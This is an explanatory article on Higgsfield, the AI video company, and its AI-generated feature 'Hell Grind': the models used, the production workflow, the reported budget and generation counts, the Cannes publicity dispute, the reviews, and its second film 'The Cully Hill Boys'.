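# Higgsfield Academy and the published prompts of the AI film "Hell Grind"

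## Higgsfield and AI video before the film

In August 2026 Higgsfield, a San Francisco company that sells AI tools for making images and video, published the prompts behind "Hell Grind", a 95-minute film it generated with AI and showed at the Cannes film market in May. TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film ‘Hell Grind’ Wants to Teach You* (2026) reported the release and the launch of Higgsfield Academy, a free online school that teaches the same methods. In a funding announcement on 17 August, Higgsfield (2026) also offered free, complete access to the film's project files inside its own software.

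### Making video with a model

A video model is an AI system that produces short clips. The user writes a prompt describing what should happen on screen and usually attaches reference images that show how a person, place or object should look. Each run of the model, called a generation, takes a few minutes and produces one clip. The user then keeps the clip or runs the model again.

Running a prompt again is normal, because the same prompt rarely gives the same clip twice. Models of this kind typically start from random noise and turn it into video, so a second run with identical inputs may bring a different gesture, a different camera path or a door on the other side of the room. According to OpenAI's *How Higgsfield turns simple ideas into cinematic social videos* (2026), customers who once went through five or six prompts to get a usable video now tended to need one or two attempts. This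 is only a rough guide to how many attempts are wasted, because OpenAI was then supplying Higgsfield and had reason to present the product favourably, and because the figure concerns short social media adverts, which seldom have to match earlier clips.

"Hell Grind" relied mainly on Seedance 2.0, a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the model's limits in spring 2026. Clips lasted 4 to 15 seconds, at 480 or 720 pixels on the shorter edge. Along with text, a user could supply up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. Higgsfield's product page, *Seedance 2.0*, lists the same maximums for each file type but allows only 12 files in total per generation. An image might define a face, and a video clip might show a movement to copy. The model generates speech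 and sound effects along with the picture, and it can put several shots into a single clip. At the time, it ranked first or second on two public leaderboards where people vote blind between rival clips.

Fifteen seconds is long enough for an advert, but a 95-minute film needs at least 380 generations, even if every clip runs to full length and is good enough to keep. The model carries nothing over from one generation to the next. If the prompt for the two-hundredth clip asks only for a man in a leather jacket, the man and the jacket may look different from those in the first. Filmmakers use the word continuity for keeping faces, clothes, positions, light and props the same from shot to shot. On a film set, much of this takes no effort because the actor can wear the same jacket each day. With a video model, anything missing from both the prompt and the reference images is liable to change.

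ByteDance itself lists unstable detail, inaccurate lettering and difficulty keeping several subjects consistent as weaknesses of Seedance 2.0. The last weakness affects any scene with a group in it.

The usual remedy is to give the model all the information again for every clip. Higgsfield's software automates part of this by letting users save a character, location or prop with its reference images as an "Element", then add it to a prompt by typing @ and its name. *What's new*, Higgsfield's running log of product changes, describes Elements working this way with Kling, a rival Chinese video model. The video model still has no memory between clips. The software supplies the same images each time, which reduces the variation but can't remove it, because the model has to generate the face again from a new angle and in new light.

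Higgsfield charges credits for each attempt, which customers get through a monthly plan or buy separately. The price depends on the model and the quality setting, and it appears on the Generate button before the run. When faults at the suppliers of Kling and Seedance caused generations to fail in autumn 2026, Higgsfield returned the credits automatically. Those refunds were for technical failures, not for clips that arrived but looked wrong.

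*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* put the price of Seedance 2.0 at $0.30 per second of output with sound. At that rate, a 15-second clip would cost $4.50. Generating 95 minutes of footage would cost $1,710 if the filmmakers used all of it, but the actual cost of a film depends mostly on how much they discard.

### From a selfie app to other companies' models

Alex Mashrabov co-founded Higgsfield in 2023 with Yerzat Dulat, an engineer who became chief technology officer, and Mahi de Silva, a Silicon Valley executive who had run the video app company Triller. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, bought Mashrabov's earlier video startup, AI Factory, for $166 million in 2019, according to Higgsfield's *Meet the Team*, and he went on to lead generative AI at Snap.

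Mashrabov has almost certainly been Higgsfield's chief executive throughout, although TheWrap's August article calls de Silva "co-founder and CEO". Higgsfield's funding announcement of the same day names Mashrabov as chief executive, as do its release on its first funding in April 2024 and the company's news of October 2026. De Silva was chief strategy officer in the September 2025 funding release that Digital Media Net carried, and conference biographies from 2026, such as IPEM's *Mahi De Silva*, give him the same title. There is no sign that the post changed hands.

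Higgsfield first planned to build its own video model. Menlo Ventures, which led its $8 million seed round, described the investment in *Menlo’s Investment in Higgsfield* (2024) as a bet on "world models", AI systems that learn from video how the physical world behaves. Higgsfield's first product was a more modest phone app called Diffuse. McKay reported in *Higgsfield AI Raises $8M to Bring Personalized AI to Social Media* that the app used a selfie to put a lifelike version of the user into invented scenes, and that it ran on a preview of Higgsfield's own model. A second version, still only for phones, followed in August 2024.

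Mashrabov told the research firm Sacra that the app reached a million users in two months but had trouble keeping them, in an interview by Asplund titled *Alex Mashrabov, CEO of Higgsfield, on orchestrating AI video models*. The people who got the most out of video generation turned out to be visual effects artists and professional marketers, who wanted finer control than a phone screen allows. Higgsfield's growth came from the desktop product it launched for them on 31 March 2025.

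The new product relied on other companies' models. By February 2026 it offered 12 of them, and Higgsfield had become the largest customer of OpenAI's Sora 2 video model by both spending and usage, according to Forbes' *Racist Videos And Payment Problems* (2026). Mashrabov told Asplund that this approach was faster, because a laboratory that trains large video models can change course once a quarter at best, whereas a company that builds on top of them can improve its product every day. Higgsfield continued to do some research, mainly on post-training, which means training a finished model further for a narrower job.

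The approach also leaves the company exposed to its suppliers. In March 2026, weeks after Forbes named Higgsfield as Sora 2's biggest customer, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. Higgsfield could move its customers to Seedance, Kling or Google's Veo, which a company with only its own model could not have done. But Sacra's *Higgsfield*, a profile of the business, points out that ByteDance and Google also sell their models directly to the same users, through Dreamina and Flow. Higgsfield therefore has to earn its margin from what it adds around the models.

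One of its additions is Soul, a family of image models that Higgsfield trains itself. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, makes clear in its description of the training that Soul turns text into still images, although it calls Soul 2 a video model in one place. Reuters' *Higgsfield’s valuation soars fourfold to US$5.4 billion in six months* (2026) also describes Soul as an image tool. Still images matter to filmmaking because they can serve as reference images that keep a character's appearance consistent.

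Higgsfield also added a layer that writes instructions for the user. In January 2026, OpenAI described how it worked. The user pastes in a product link or types a vague request, and language models turn it into a plan covering story, pacing and camera movement before the video model generates anything. The user never sees the detailed instructions, which OpenAI presented as an advantage. Seven months later, Higgsfield was inviting people to read long prompts line by line. These prompts were for a different audience, because filmmakers have to control every shot, while a shop owner who needs a quick advert has no wish to learn about lenses.

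Cinema Studio serves the second group. It was new in January 2026, when OpenAI described it as a workspace for trailers and short films, and it keeps a project's assets and shots together. According to Higgsfield's *AI Movie Maker* page, users set the genre, camera, lens and colour of each scene and build the film scene by scene. NVIDIA counts 1,296 virtual lenses among the controls. The software has been updated since "Hell Grind" was made. Sacra reports that Cinema Studio 4.0 runs on Seedance 2.5, which accepts up to 50 references and makes clips of up to 30 seconds. That is twice the clip length available to the film's makers, so some of their workarounds may no longer be necessary for anyone using the film's files today.

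### Money and customers

Higgsfield raised $50 million in September 2025 and another $80 million in January 2026, when investors valued it at more than $1.3 billion. On 1 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI video startup Higgsfield eyes a $5bn valuation* that the company was in talks to raise up to $500 million at a valuation of $5 billion. The round closed in August, raising $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, with the investment firm DST Global in the lead. Higgsfield (2026) announced on 23 October that NVIDIA and the investment firm TCV had joined the round. The valuation may have risen again since then. On 7 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI video startup Higgsfield nears a $15bn valuation, Bloomberg reports*, relayed news that another deal was close to completion.

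Revenue grew even faster, by the measure that the company prefers.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $11 million | Asplund |
| November 2025 | $100 million | Asplund |
| January 2026 | $200 million | Forbes |
| Early February 2026 | over $300 million | Forbes |
| By July 2026 | $500 million | Constantin |
| August 2026 | $700 million | Reuters |
| September 2026 | over $1 billion | Higgsfield |
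| End of October 2026 | $1.35 billion (estimate) | Sacra |

These figures are run rates, which scale a recent period of sales up to a full year. If the company worked from monthly sales, $500 million means roughly $42 million in the latest month. Higgsfield had not necessarily taken in $500 million. Dina (2026) points out in *Higgsfield Series B* that the measure flatters a company growing this quickly. The figures also date quickly; TheWrap was still using $500 million on the day Higgsfield announced $700 million. Higgsfield has to pay for the models and computers behind every clip, so its revenue is not all profit. Sacra says the company reported in September that its cash flow had broken even over the previous couple of months.

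Forbes counted 300,000 paying Higgsfield users in early 2026. By September, according to Sacra, the company had nearly a million paying subscribers, about 3% of its more than 32 million users. Businesses brought in less than a quarter of revenue in January and most of it by August, Dina reports. They are largely advertising agencies, online retailers and in-house marketing teams. Mashrabov pitches them on cost, and told Asplund that the price of a minute of commercial video could fall from $100,000 to perhaps $500. NVIDIA names Qatar Airways and the AI advertising agency Secret Level among the customers.

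Higgsfield also claims 390 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and more than 170,000 corporate accounts. The first number is hard to interpret because, as the company words it, a few employees with accounts might be enough for a corporation to count.

Sacra reports that subscriptions have fallen from over 90% of Higgsfield's revenue to just over 60%, because customers increasingly buy extra capacity when their monthly allowance runs out. Higgsfield earns more when people generate more, so free lessons can pay for themselves by getting people to use its tools. TheWrap describes the Academy as partly a way to bring people to Cinema Studio.

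Film companies are a smaller part of Higgsfield's customer base, and less is known about them. De Silva told TheWrap that Higgsfield had helped filmmakers with reshoots and visual effects, but he would not describe its Hollywood customers in more detail. "We are not in the content creation business," he said, explaining that studios might hesitate to buy tools from a competitor. By that account, "Hell Grind" was made to demonstrate what the software could do.

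### Disputes over marketing

Higgsfield's promotion had got it into trouble before the film. In February 2026 the social network X suspended the company's account. No Film School's *Higgsfield AI Gets Its X Account Suspended* found no explanation beyond X's standard notice about rule violations, though complaints about the company were circulating widely. Mashrabov replied on his personal account with a statement that PiunikaWeb (2026) reproduced. He said that Higgsfield had always supported creators but had not always made this clear. He also said that some of its public statements had cast doubt on that support, and that the company would do better.

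Forbes published its investigation a day later. Higgsfield had offered Tim Soret, a video game director in London, $200 to share a post about Vibe Motion, a new tool that turns text into animated graphics. He was also to share a clip from a kit of ready-made marketing material. Soret noticed that the clips lacked the usual oddities of AI video. Forbes examined the material and reported that some of it appeared to be templates from the stock footage site Envato with Higgsfield's logo added. Soret did not post any of it, but others did.

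De Silva told Forbes that a marketing employee had put the kit together for "ideation purposes" and that it had gone out to creators by mistake, after the company's processes went "haywire". He was less apologetic about the general approach, saying Higgsfield had learned from X that controversial content gets attention. With that history, Higgsfield has a particular reason to publish the film's generation records, since outsiders can use them to check what the models made.

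## How "Hell Grind" was made and what it cost

Aitore Zholdaskali directed "Hell Grind" and wrote it with Adilkhan Yerzhanov. Zholdaskali is a Kazakh director whose feature *Sicko* premiered at the Rotterdam festival, and Yerzhanov has twice had films in the official programme at Cannes. The team had 15 directors, cinematographers and editors, according to Higgsfield's press release, published in The Philippine Herald as *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*. Most of them worked together in Almaty, Kazakhstan, and a few joined remotely, according to Screen Daily. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* notes that many of the 15 are billed as directors because several people each took charge of a part of the film.

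In the story, four street thieves called Roco, Lulu, Jax and Rein try to rob a museum. Roco sets off an ancient artefact there that sends Lulu through a portal to the underworld. The others go after her through a Tibetan temple and feudal Japan, while Roco becomes increasingly hard to recognise.

The film has no actors, and AI models generated every performance. However, Roco's looks come from a Higgsfield employee, as Mashrabov told Barlow for *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* (2026).

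### From script to finished film

The team used different models for different jobs. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *价值350万的“提示词”开源了，揭秘全球首部全AI生成的电影长片* (2026), lists them:

| Model | Maker | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | Video and dialogue |
| Soul Cinema | Higgsfield | Images of characters and sets |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | Changes to images |
| Seedream 4.5 | ByteDance | Changes to images |
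| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | Changes to images |

Higgsfield left the last three out of its press release and credited Soul Cast, another of its own models, which the directors used to design the characters.

Accounts of how the script was written differ. Mashrabov told Screen Daily that the filmmakers had developed the idea and script over several years, and Higgsfield's head of communications described the writing as fundamentally human. According to Westfield's *The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026), he told a reporter at the New York screening that AI wrote only a few short filler moments, which he thought were noticeably weaker than the rest. But the first episode of the company's filmed production diary describes a larger role for AI. According to Video Highlight's summary of the episode, *World's First Ever 80 Minute AI Film*, the team finalised the script in three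 days with a custom system that had information about the characters and tone. Higgsfield's description of the video calls this a "custom screenwriting skill", a set of written instructions for an AI assistant. Both accounts can be true if people invented the story and an assistant helped them turn it into a shooting script, but then AI probably contributed more than filler.

The next step was to create the assets. The fullest description is in *You're using Seedance 2.0 wrong (try this massive time-saver instead)*, an interview with two of the directors by the AI filmmaker pjace. It covers the first episode, which Higgsfield made before deciding on a feature. The directors agreed on a look using mood boards, which they shared in an app they had built for the purpose. They then made sheets for each character with a front view, a back view and a close-up, and further sheets for different emotional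 and physical states. For the museum, they generated one master image, worked out five camera angles from it and joined them into a single reference picture. They needed three versions of that picture because the building starts intact, gets wrecked in a fight and is dark for the climax.

Before generating video of a complicated scene, the filmmakers built a crude model of the location in Blender, a free 3D program, with coloured shapes standing in for the characters. They gave these layouts and the script to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, which used them to write prompts.

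Each director then generated the scenes for a separate section in 15-second clips. Higgsfield split the feature among teams and asked each for 2.5 usable minutes a day for two weeks. The diary mentions six directors. If each led a team that met the target, they would have produced 210 minutes, leaving plenty of room for bad days and cuts.

For the first episode, each director assembled a section and sent it to a lead editor, who combined them. The team matched the colours of the clips in DaVinci Resolve, a standard colour-grading program, and added film grain and a soft glow to hide the hard digital edges. For the feature, 爱范儿 lists editing, repair, colour and sound as the stages after generation.

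### What the 14 days cover

The two weeks in Higgsfield's publicity cover generation only. The press release refers to a "14-day generation window", and 爱范儿 places it after the team finished its assets and before editing began. Much of the press left this out. Barlow, for instance, wrote that the whole film took two weeks.

When the first diary episode ended, the script was ready, the assets were on a shared canvas, and generation was about to start, less than a month before Cannes. Subtracting the 14 days leaves roughly two weeks at most for finishing the film. It may have been less, because CentralasianLIGHT's *Kazakh Startups Presented First Full-Length Film Created by AI at Cannes* (2026), citing the Kazakh business outlet Kursiv, reports that the whole film took under three weeks.

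None of this includes the first episode. El.kz's *Director of "Auru" presents AI-generated horror film at Cannes* points out that Higgsfield had put a 22-minute pilot with the same four thieves and portal on YouTube about a month before Cannes. The company's own statistics count the first episode as the opening 25 minutes of the feature. If the film reused the pilot's footage, the 14 days produced about 70 minutes rather than 95.

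Seedance 2.0 opened to Higgsfield's customers in April 2026, according to King of Computer Media's *Behind the Scenes of Hell Grind, the First AI Feature Film* (2026), and the film had its full premiere on 21 May. Unless the team had early access to the model, it must have generated all the video, including the pilot, within about seven weeks, which is very fast for a feature.

The difference matters to people who do this work for a living. pjace, who admired the film's workflow, complained in the same article that "made this in a few days" stories were hurting studios like his. That week, a major studio had asked him to make an advert in a few days.

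### The budget and the counts

Higgsfield said the film cost just under $500,000, including $400,000 for computing. It also said the team generated 16,181 clips to get the 253 shots in the first 25 minutes. King of Computer Media reported that those clips cost up to $69,000. The reporter at the New York screening put the footage for the whole film at about 100 hours. The production files that Higgsfield opened in August hold 115,451 items by 爱范儿's count, each with its prompt and reference images.

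| Measure | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost per finished minute | $500,000 ÷ 95 | about $5,300 |
| Footage generated per minute used | 100 hours ÷ 95 minutes | about 63 to 1 |
| Clips generated per final shot, first 25 minutes | 16,181 ÷ 253 | about 64 to 1 |
| Computing cost per generation record | $400,000 ÷ 115,451 | about $3.50 |
| Computing cost per clip, first 25 minutes | $69,000 ÷ 16,181 | about $4.26 |

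The ratios of 63 and 64 to 1 measure different things, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one. One compares running times for the whole film. The other compares the number of clips with the number of shots in the first quarter, where shots average six seconds and one clip can contain several.

The $3.50 average combines cheap still images with costly video, so it is not the price of either. The records must include many stills if the 100-hour figure is right. Seedance clips last at least four seconds, so 100 hours can hold no more than 90,000 of them. If most ran to 15 seconds, as the directors described, there were only about 24,000 clips, and the other 91,000 records would be mostly images.

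The 100 hours are hard to reconcile with the computing bill, though. At the list price of $0.30 per second, 100 hours of video would cost $108,000, about a quarter of the bill. The remaining $292,000 would have to pay for the stills, at more than $3 each, when a still normally costs cents. The $69,000 spent on the first 25 minutes is also hard to reconcile with the 100 hours. At list price it would buy about 64 hours of video, leaving only 36 hours for the other 70 minutes of the film, which include most of its battles.

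Most likely, the team generated well over 100 hours of video, or the figure covers only the footage made after the pilot. At list price, the whole $400,000 would have bought 370 hours of video, or about 234 minutes for each minute on screen. The true ratio of generated to final footage is probably between 63 to 1 and 234 to 1.

Another possibility is that Higgsfield paid less than the published $400,000. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* took the budget to mean what the generations "cost (or would cost)" on Higgsfield's platform. The diary's budget of 10 million credits fits that reading, because the price of credits includes Higgsfield's margin. Higgsfield also buys model time in bulk, and ByteDance had reason to charge it less, since ByteDance's cloud platform, Volcengine, premiered the film at Cannes as a showcase for Seedance (TechNode, 2026). An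 outside filmmaker repeating the work would pay the customer's price.

The total is also a round number, and it stayed the same when the film's length changed. An earlier version of the press text, which JoBlo quoted, gives the same $500,000, $400,000 and 14 days for an 80-minute feature, which would be $6,250 a minute. At either length, the cost is more than ten times the $500 a minute that Mashrabov quoted to Asplund for broadcast-quality AI video, though he was talking mainly about advertising.

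### Whether the work got easier

According to the production files, one action scene in the middle of the film used 4,000 to 5,000 generations, while a late group of scenes needed 10 to 20 each. The team filed 14,593 of the records, about 13%, as rework.

Some of this is surely a learning curve. By the end, the directors had a rule for when to stop rewording a prompt. If a shot still failed after 10 to 15 attempts, 爱范儿 reports, they assumed that better wording would not fix it, and they cut an action, split the shot in two or moved the camera. A team that follows this rule can't use thousands of generations on one scene unless the scene has a great many shots.

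But action scenes with several characters are the hardest for a video model to generate. Mashrabov told Screen Daily that such scenes still felt like "a slot machine", and that some shots took hundreds of attempts before the characters were in the right places and the action made sense. A quiet conversation at the end of a film would need fewer attempts even if the filmmakers had learned nothing. Separating the effect of learning from that of scene difficulty would require comparing similarly difficult scenes from early and late in the production.

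Whatever the team learned, it does not seem to have made the later part of the film cheaper per minute either. If the first 25 minutes cost $69,000 to generate, they cost about $2,800 a minute. That leaves $331,000 of the $400,000 for the remaining 70 minutes, or about $4,700 a minute. The later part may have cost more because it had more fighting, and the $69,000 may leave out the images made for the pilot.

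The directors told pjace that they could pick the best three or four cuts from every 20 generations, or about one in six. Higgsfield counted only one final shot for every 64 clips over the same first episode. The directors were probably describing a scene that was going well, whereas Higgsfield's total includes every test and abandoned idea.

### Comparison with a conventional film

Mashrabov says a comparable film made the traditional way would cost about $50 million, a hundred times as much as "Hell Grind". He has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the press release gives no breakdown of the estimate.

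The production diary contains a much lower estimate of the conventional cost. Chuck Russell, who directed *The Mask*, guessed that similar material would cost at least $5 million to make conventionally, which would make the AI film only ten times cheaper. Screen Daily reports that his company has a partnership with Higgsfield, so he is not a neutral judge. He may also have meant just the 22-minute pilot, which was all that existed at the time. At the same cost per minute, a 95-minute film would cost about $22 million, and the AI film would be about 43 times cheaper. Estimates from two people friendly to the project therefore range from 10 to 100 times cheaper.

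Comparing one stage of making "Hell Grind" with the whole of a conventional production can make the conventional film seem to take hundreds of times as much labour. Fifteen people working for 14 days is 210 days of work, and an imaginary crew of 200 working 250 days each would do 238 times as much. If all 15 people had worked every day of the seven weeks, they would have put in about 750 days, and the ratio would drop to 67. Neither calculation includes the years of writing or the work of the engineers who built Higgsfield's tools.

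Hours would measure the labour better than calendar days, and other AI filmmakers have recorded them. Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, reports that one person worked 242 hours on the short "Catacombs", which comes to about 13 generations an hour. The 15 people on the "Hell Grind" team would each have had to make about 550 records a day, or 46 an hour over a 12-hour day, to produce all 115,451 in their 14 days. That is conceivable, because a user can start several generations at once, but it is more likely that many of the records, and the labour behind them, date from before or after the two weeks.

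The budget has similar gaps. After computing costs, at most $100,000 remained for everything else. Split among 15 people, that is less than $6,700 each, even with nothing spent on sound, equipment or an office. Some of the 15 were Higgsfield employees, and the company may well have counted their salaries elsewhere. Wages are also far lower in Almaty than in Los Angeles, which would make a conventional shoot in Almaty cheaper too.

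Announcements of this kind often leave out the cost of labour. Prof G Media describes an AI film about protests in Iran, shown at the Tribeca festival, with a budget of roughly $2,000, all spent on software subscriptions and computing. Its maker, Koosha, built every frame in a London flat and voiced all the characters himself, but the budget doesn't count his labour.

A fair cost comparison would use the same script for every version. An independent producer would estimate the cost of "Hell Grind" as a live-action film shot in Kazakhstan with digital effects, and again as an animated film, which is the closer comparison because it also needs no sets or cameras. Every estimate would include all paid hours from the first draft to the final sound mix, and the AI estimate would count generations at the price customers pay. The producer would also have to allow for quality, since reviewers found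 the people on screen unconvincing and a studio would not accept that in a $50 million film.

The AI version would probably still be much cheaper for this story, which includes demons, a ruined museum and feudal Japan. Even if the missing labour doubled the cost to $1 million, that would be a fifth of Russell's lowest figure. The saving would shrink for a film about two people talking in a kitchen, which is cheap to shoot with a camera and depends on faces, which the models do worst.

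## The Cannes screening, the reviews and a second film

Higgsfield showed "Hell Grind" in Cannes in May 2026, during the Cannes Film Festival, but the film was not in the festival's official selection. Screen Daily reports that Higgsfield presented the trailer on 16 May at a private industry event it hosted on the old port with Goldfinch, a British film finance company, and premiered the full film on 21 May at the Olympia cinema.

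### In Cannes but not at the festival

A festival spokesperson said the film had not screened in the official programme and that third parties had organised the event where it was shown, as Landymore reported in *Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong*. After the article was published, Higgsfield replied that it had shown the film at the Marché du Film, the trade market beside the festival where producers look for buyers.

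The two statements may well describe different events. The spokesperson pointed to Screen Daily's coverage, which was mostly about the 16 May preview. The premiere seems to have been a market screening. According to JoBlo's *The explosive trailer for Hell Grind presents the first sci-fi heist film*, published before the premiere, the film would screen to the market on 21 May. JoBlo's editor-in-chief attended a market screening by invitation and reviewed the film in *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026). Ruimy (2026), in *‘Hell Grind’*, also describes the film moving from a third-party event to the market.

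Festival programmers choose the official selection, but the market, according to Landymore, will show any film whose makers pay enough, so a market screening is not a sign of quality. The market has previously shown the B-movie "Sharknado". Yerzhanov, the co-writer of "Hell Grind", has had a film in the official selection. His "The Gentle Indifference of the World" played in the Un Certain Regard section in 2018, and the publicity for "Hell Grind" mentioned it.

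The publicity was inconsistent about Cannes. The press release in The Philippine Herald refers accurately to an industry preview "in Cannes", but a billing for the trailer, quoted by No Film School, falsely described the film as "now screening at the Cannes Film Festival". Mashrabov wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "just premiered at Cannes" and called Cannes the place where new cinema gets legitimised. The director John Washburn replied that the Olympia was not a festival venue and that the post was misleading at best.

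Journalists who cover Cannes know this tactic. In *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*, Bleasdale describes it as a publicist's trick: the publicist holds an event in the town during the festival, announces that the client appeared "at Cannes", and hopes nobody checks. Creative Bloq likens it to musicians who book a pub gig in the town of Glastonbury and tell people they were on at the festival.

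The Cannes publicity worked, at least for a few days. The Wall Street Journal reported that the film was debuting at the festival, and India's public broadcaster reported a festival premiere in News On AIR's *New film made entirely using AI premiered at Cannes Film Festival* (2026). Landymore found that the Journal had not changed its story.

Film festivals do sometimes select AI features. Tribeca accepted "Dreams of Violets", the low-budget film about repression in Iran, a few weeks later. The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* called it an insult to filmmakers everywhere.

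### Who could see the film, and when

In June Higgsfield showed the film to guests and reporters in private cinemas in New York and London. The film was also screened in Moscow. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Москве состоялся показ фильма из Канн, полностью созданного нейросетью* (2026) reported on 29 June that this was the only screening there so far, but that distributors were interested and might release the film in cinemas.

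A week after the premiere, the public could watch only the 22-minute first episode online, according to Notebookcheck's *“First 95-minute AI movie” with skateboards, demons and plenty of online criticism*. Higgsfield's website asked anyone who wanted the second episode to register and say what they might use the company's tools for, then offered only to notify them when it came out. By 8 August the writers at 爱范儿 had watched the whole film.

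Most early online comments are therefore about the trailer or the first episode. The more useful reviews come from the few writers who saw all 95 minutes.

### What the reviewers thought

None of them mistook it for a film with real actors. JoBlo's editor thought the characters' eyes showed they weren't real, complained of a constantly jittering frame rate, and compared the sets and effects to a long video game cutscene. The New York reporter, whose review is on Westfield, called the film visually impressive, somewhere between a video game and "Planet of the Apes". Barlow saw it in London and kept trying to work out which famous actors the faces resembled. One lead looked to him a little too much like Naomi Watts.

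The reviewers did give Higgsfield credit for continuity. Barlow thought the film had largely proved that AI could keep characters consistent at this length. JoBlo's editor agreed that the character designs stayed fairly stable. This is better evidence than Barlow's opinion because the editor also called the film tedious and worse than the weakest films made by people.

The performances were less successful. About halfway through, Roco looks at a photo of the woman he loves, whom the villains have taken, and remembers growing up with her in an orphanage. The New York reporter felt sad until the characters in the flashback began to laugh in unison with their eyes wide open. Elsewhere, Roco holds a slice of pizza as if he has never seen one, and the children are creepy. Chuck Russell, Higgsfield's business partner, told Screen Daily that these were the first AI characters he had found charming,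 but he had seen only early footage.

Reviewers disagreed most about the action. Barlow thought the fights were often the best part and enjoyed them, though they never looked real. JoBlo's editor saw little choreography, weight or invention in them.

Both JoBlo's editor and the New York reporter noticed a character whose accent changed between British and American. With Seedance, a character's voice can drift between clips, just as a face can.

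The dialogue hurt the film more. JoBlo's editor found it painfully awkward and often unintentionally funny, with one Black character saying "yo" and "dawg" in nearly every sentence. The editor suspected AI or machine translation and thought the film would have worked better in the filmmakers' own language. Barlow thought it sounded like a chatbot trying to write a film, especially when a character about to die said "Cool!" Higgsfield says people wrote nearly all of the script. If so, the bad lines are not evidence against the video model, and a writer fluent in American slang could have fixed many of them.

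The plot got a mixed response. TheWrap reports that critics found it nonsensical, while the New York reporter called it passable and Barlow thought it mostly held together. JoBlo's editor noticed that the film broke neatly into segments of about 20 minutes, like a web series, and Creative Bloq reports that Higgsfield did first plan it as a series. According to Notebookcheck, online commenters on the first episode complained of choppy editing and a lack of emotional depth.

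Of the outlets that watched the whole film, 爱范儿 gave it the most favorable review. It said the film had everything a film should have, including a story with ups and downs, distinct characters, performances and direction. At one point the film reminded its reviewers of "Armor Hero", a Chinese superhero series they had watched as children. 爱范儿 also reported that many people on social media thought films like this would be the death of cinema.

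### The cases for and against

Barlow based his case for the film on how fast the technology had improved. At an AI film festival in Venice the year before, the entries typically ran about five minutes. "Hell Grind" ran an hour and a half with the same characters and a story he could follow, and a small team had made it for about half a million dollars. He called it a proof of concept more than a piece of art, and thought it succeeded on those terms.

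The New York reporter expected such tools to be hard to resist for executives trying to make action and science fiction films for less, and for independent filmmakers with big ideas and little money. Zholdaskali, the director, makes the case for independent filmmakers from his own experience. He needed ten years to get his first traditional feature made, and says that most people who started out with him never directed a film.

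A weak point in Zholdaskali's argument is that a company with a large marketing interest in the result paid for "Hell Grind". Half a million dollars is very little for an effects film, but most of the people he has in mind could not raise it.

Bleasdale makes the most thorough case against the film, although he judged it from the trailer. He accepts that the first works in a new medium are often poor, citing the Lumière brothers' film of a train arriving and "The Jazz Singer", so his objection doesn't depend on jerky images or bad dialogue. He argues that Higgsfield needed the film only to be cheap and good enough to win customers, and that the result recycles what other people have made. He sees art as people telling other people what it is like to be human, and writes that if he has to put up with bad art, he wants it to be "human bad".

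Landymore, also going by the trailer, thought Roco's love interest looked like a generic average of attractive features and found the demons equally interchangeable. Bleasdale's colleague Ed Potton of The Times, who did watch the whole film, thought it was bad but preferred it to "Her Private Hell", a new film by the established director Nicolas Winding Refn.

Better models would strengthen Barlow's case but wouldn't answer most of Bleasdale's objections. A filmmaker with a strong personal style could do more to answer them by using these tools to make something nobody else would have made. "Hell Grind" isn't such a film, and even its admirers don't claim it is.

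### Whether it was the first

In its press release, Higgsfield claims only that "Hell Grind" is the first AI-native feature produced entirely on Higgsfield. This is probably true, but it doesn't cover films made with other software. The company went further on Instagram, where it advertised the "first 95-minute AI movie", according to Notebookcheck. News On AIR reported that Higgsfield had billed it as the world's first AI feature film, and 爱范儿 used similar words in its headline.

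Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that before "Hell Grind" existed, a film about Genghis Khan had already played in Russian cinemas and was advertised as the first full-length film created by AI. That claim was also marketing, and it doesn't establish how much of the film AI made.

The answer also depends on which parts of a film a model has to make. "Hell Grind" has AI images and AI voices, but people devised the story and chose and edited the clips. A stricter definition would exclude it, while a looser one would include earlier films that combined AI images with human voices. It is easier to defend the New York reporter's description of it as the highest-profile film with entirely AI-generated visuals as of June 2026.

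### "The Cully Hill Boys"

Higgsfield's second feature, "The Cully Hill Boys", came out less than three months later. The PR Net's *Higgsfield AI Premieres "The Cully Hill Boys"* (2026) reports that it premiered on 5 August at The Glasshouse, an event space in New York. The film went online the next day, according to Daily Maverick's *A new kind of movie looks set to burn Hollywood* (2026), a column by Steven Boykey Sidley.

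It is an action comedy about struggling rappers in East London who steal a boat for a music video, find it full of cash and end up caught between two crime cartels. Zholdaskali directed it with Adilet Abish, who had also worked on "Hell Grind". This time Higgsfield used a script by an outside screenwriter from independent film, who had been trying to sell it for years.

| | "Hell Grind" | "The Cully Hill Boys" |
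|---|---|---|
| Length | 95 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Reported budget | just under $500,000 | $2 million |
| Budget per finished minute | about $5,300 | about $18,200 |
| Team | 15 | 28 |
| Reported time | 14 days of generation | four weeks |
| Video model | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |

The second film cost more than three times as much per minute as "Hell Grind". Sidley says that almost all of the money paid for computing, while Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) says that half did. Even by Semafor's figure, computing cost about $9,100 a minute, more than twice as much as for "Hell Grind". Higgsfield had a newer model and more experience by then, but evidently used them to make a better-looking film rather than a cheaper one.

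The main novelty is the cast, in which four characters have the faces of real people: Israel Adesanya, a former UFC middleweight champion; Quinton "Rampage" Jackson, a mixed martial arts veteran; N3on, a streamer on the platform Kick; and Matt "MK" Kiatipis, a streetball player. Higgsfield calls it the first fully AI-generated feature to star licensed likenesses. Sidley reports that the four signed over the rights to their likenesses and voices, and apparently visited the studio only for scanning.

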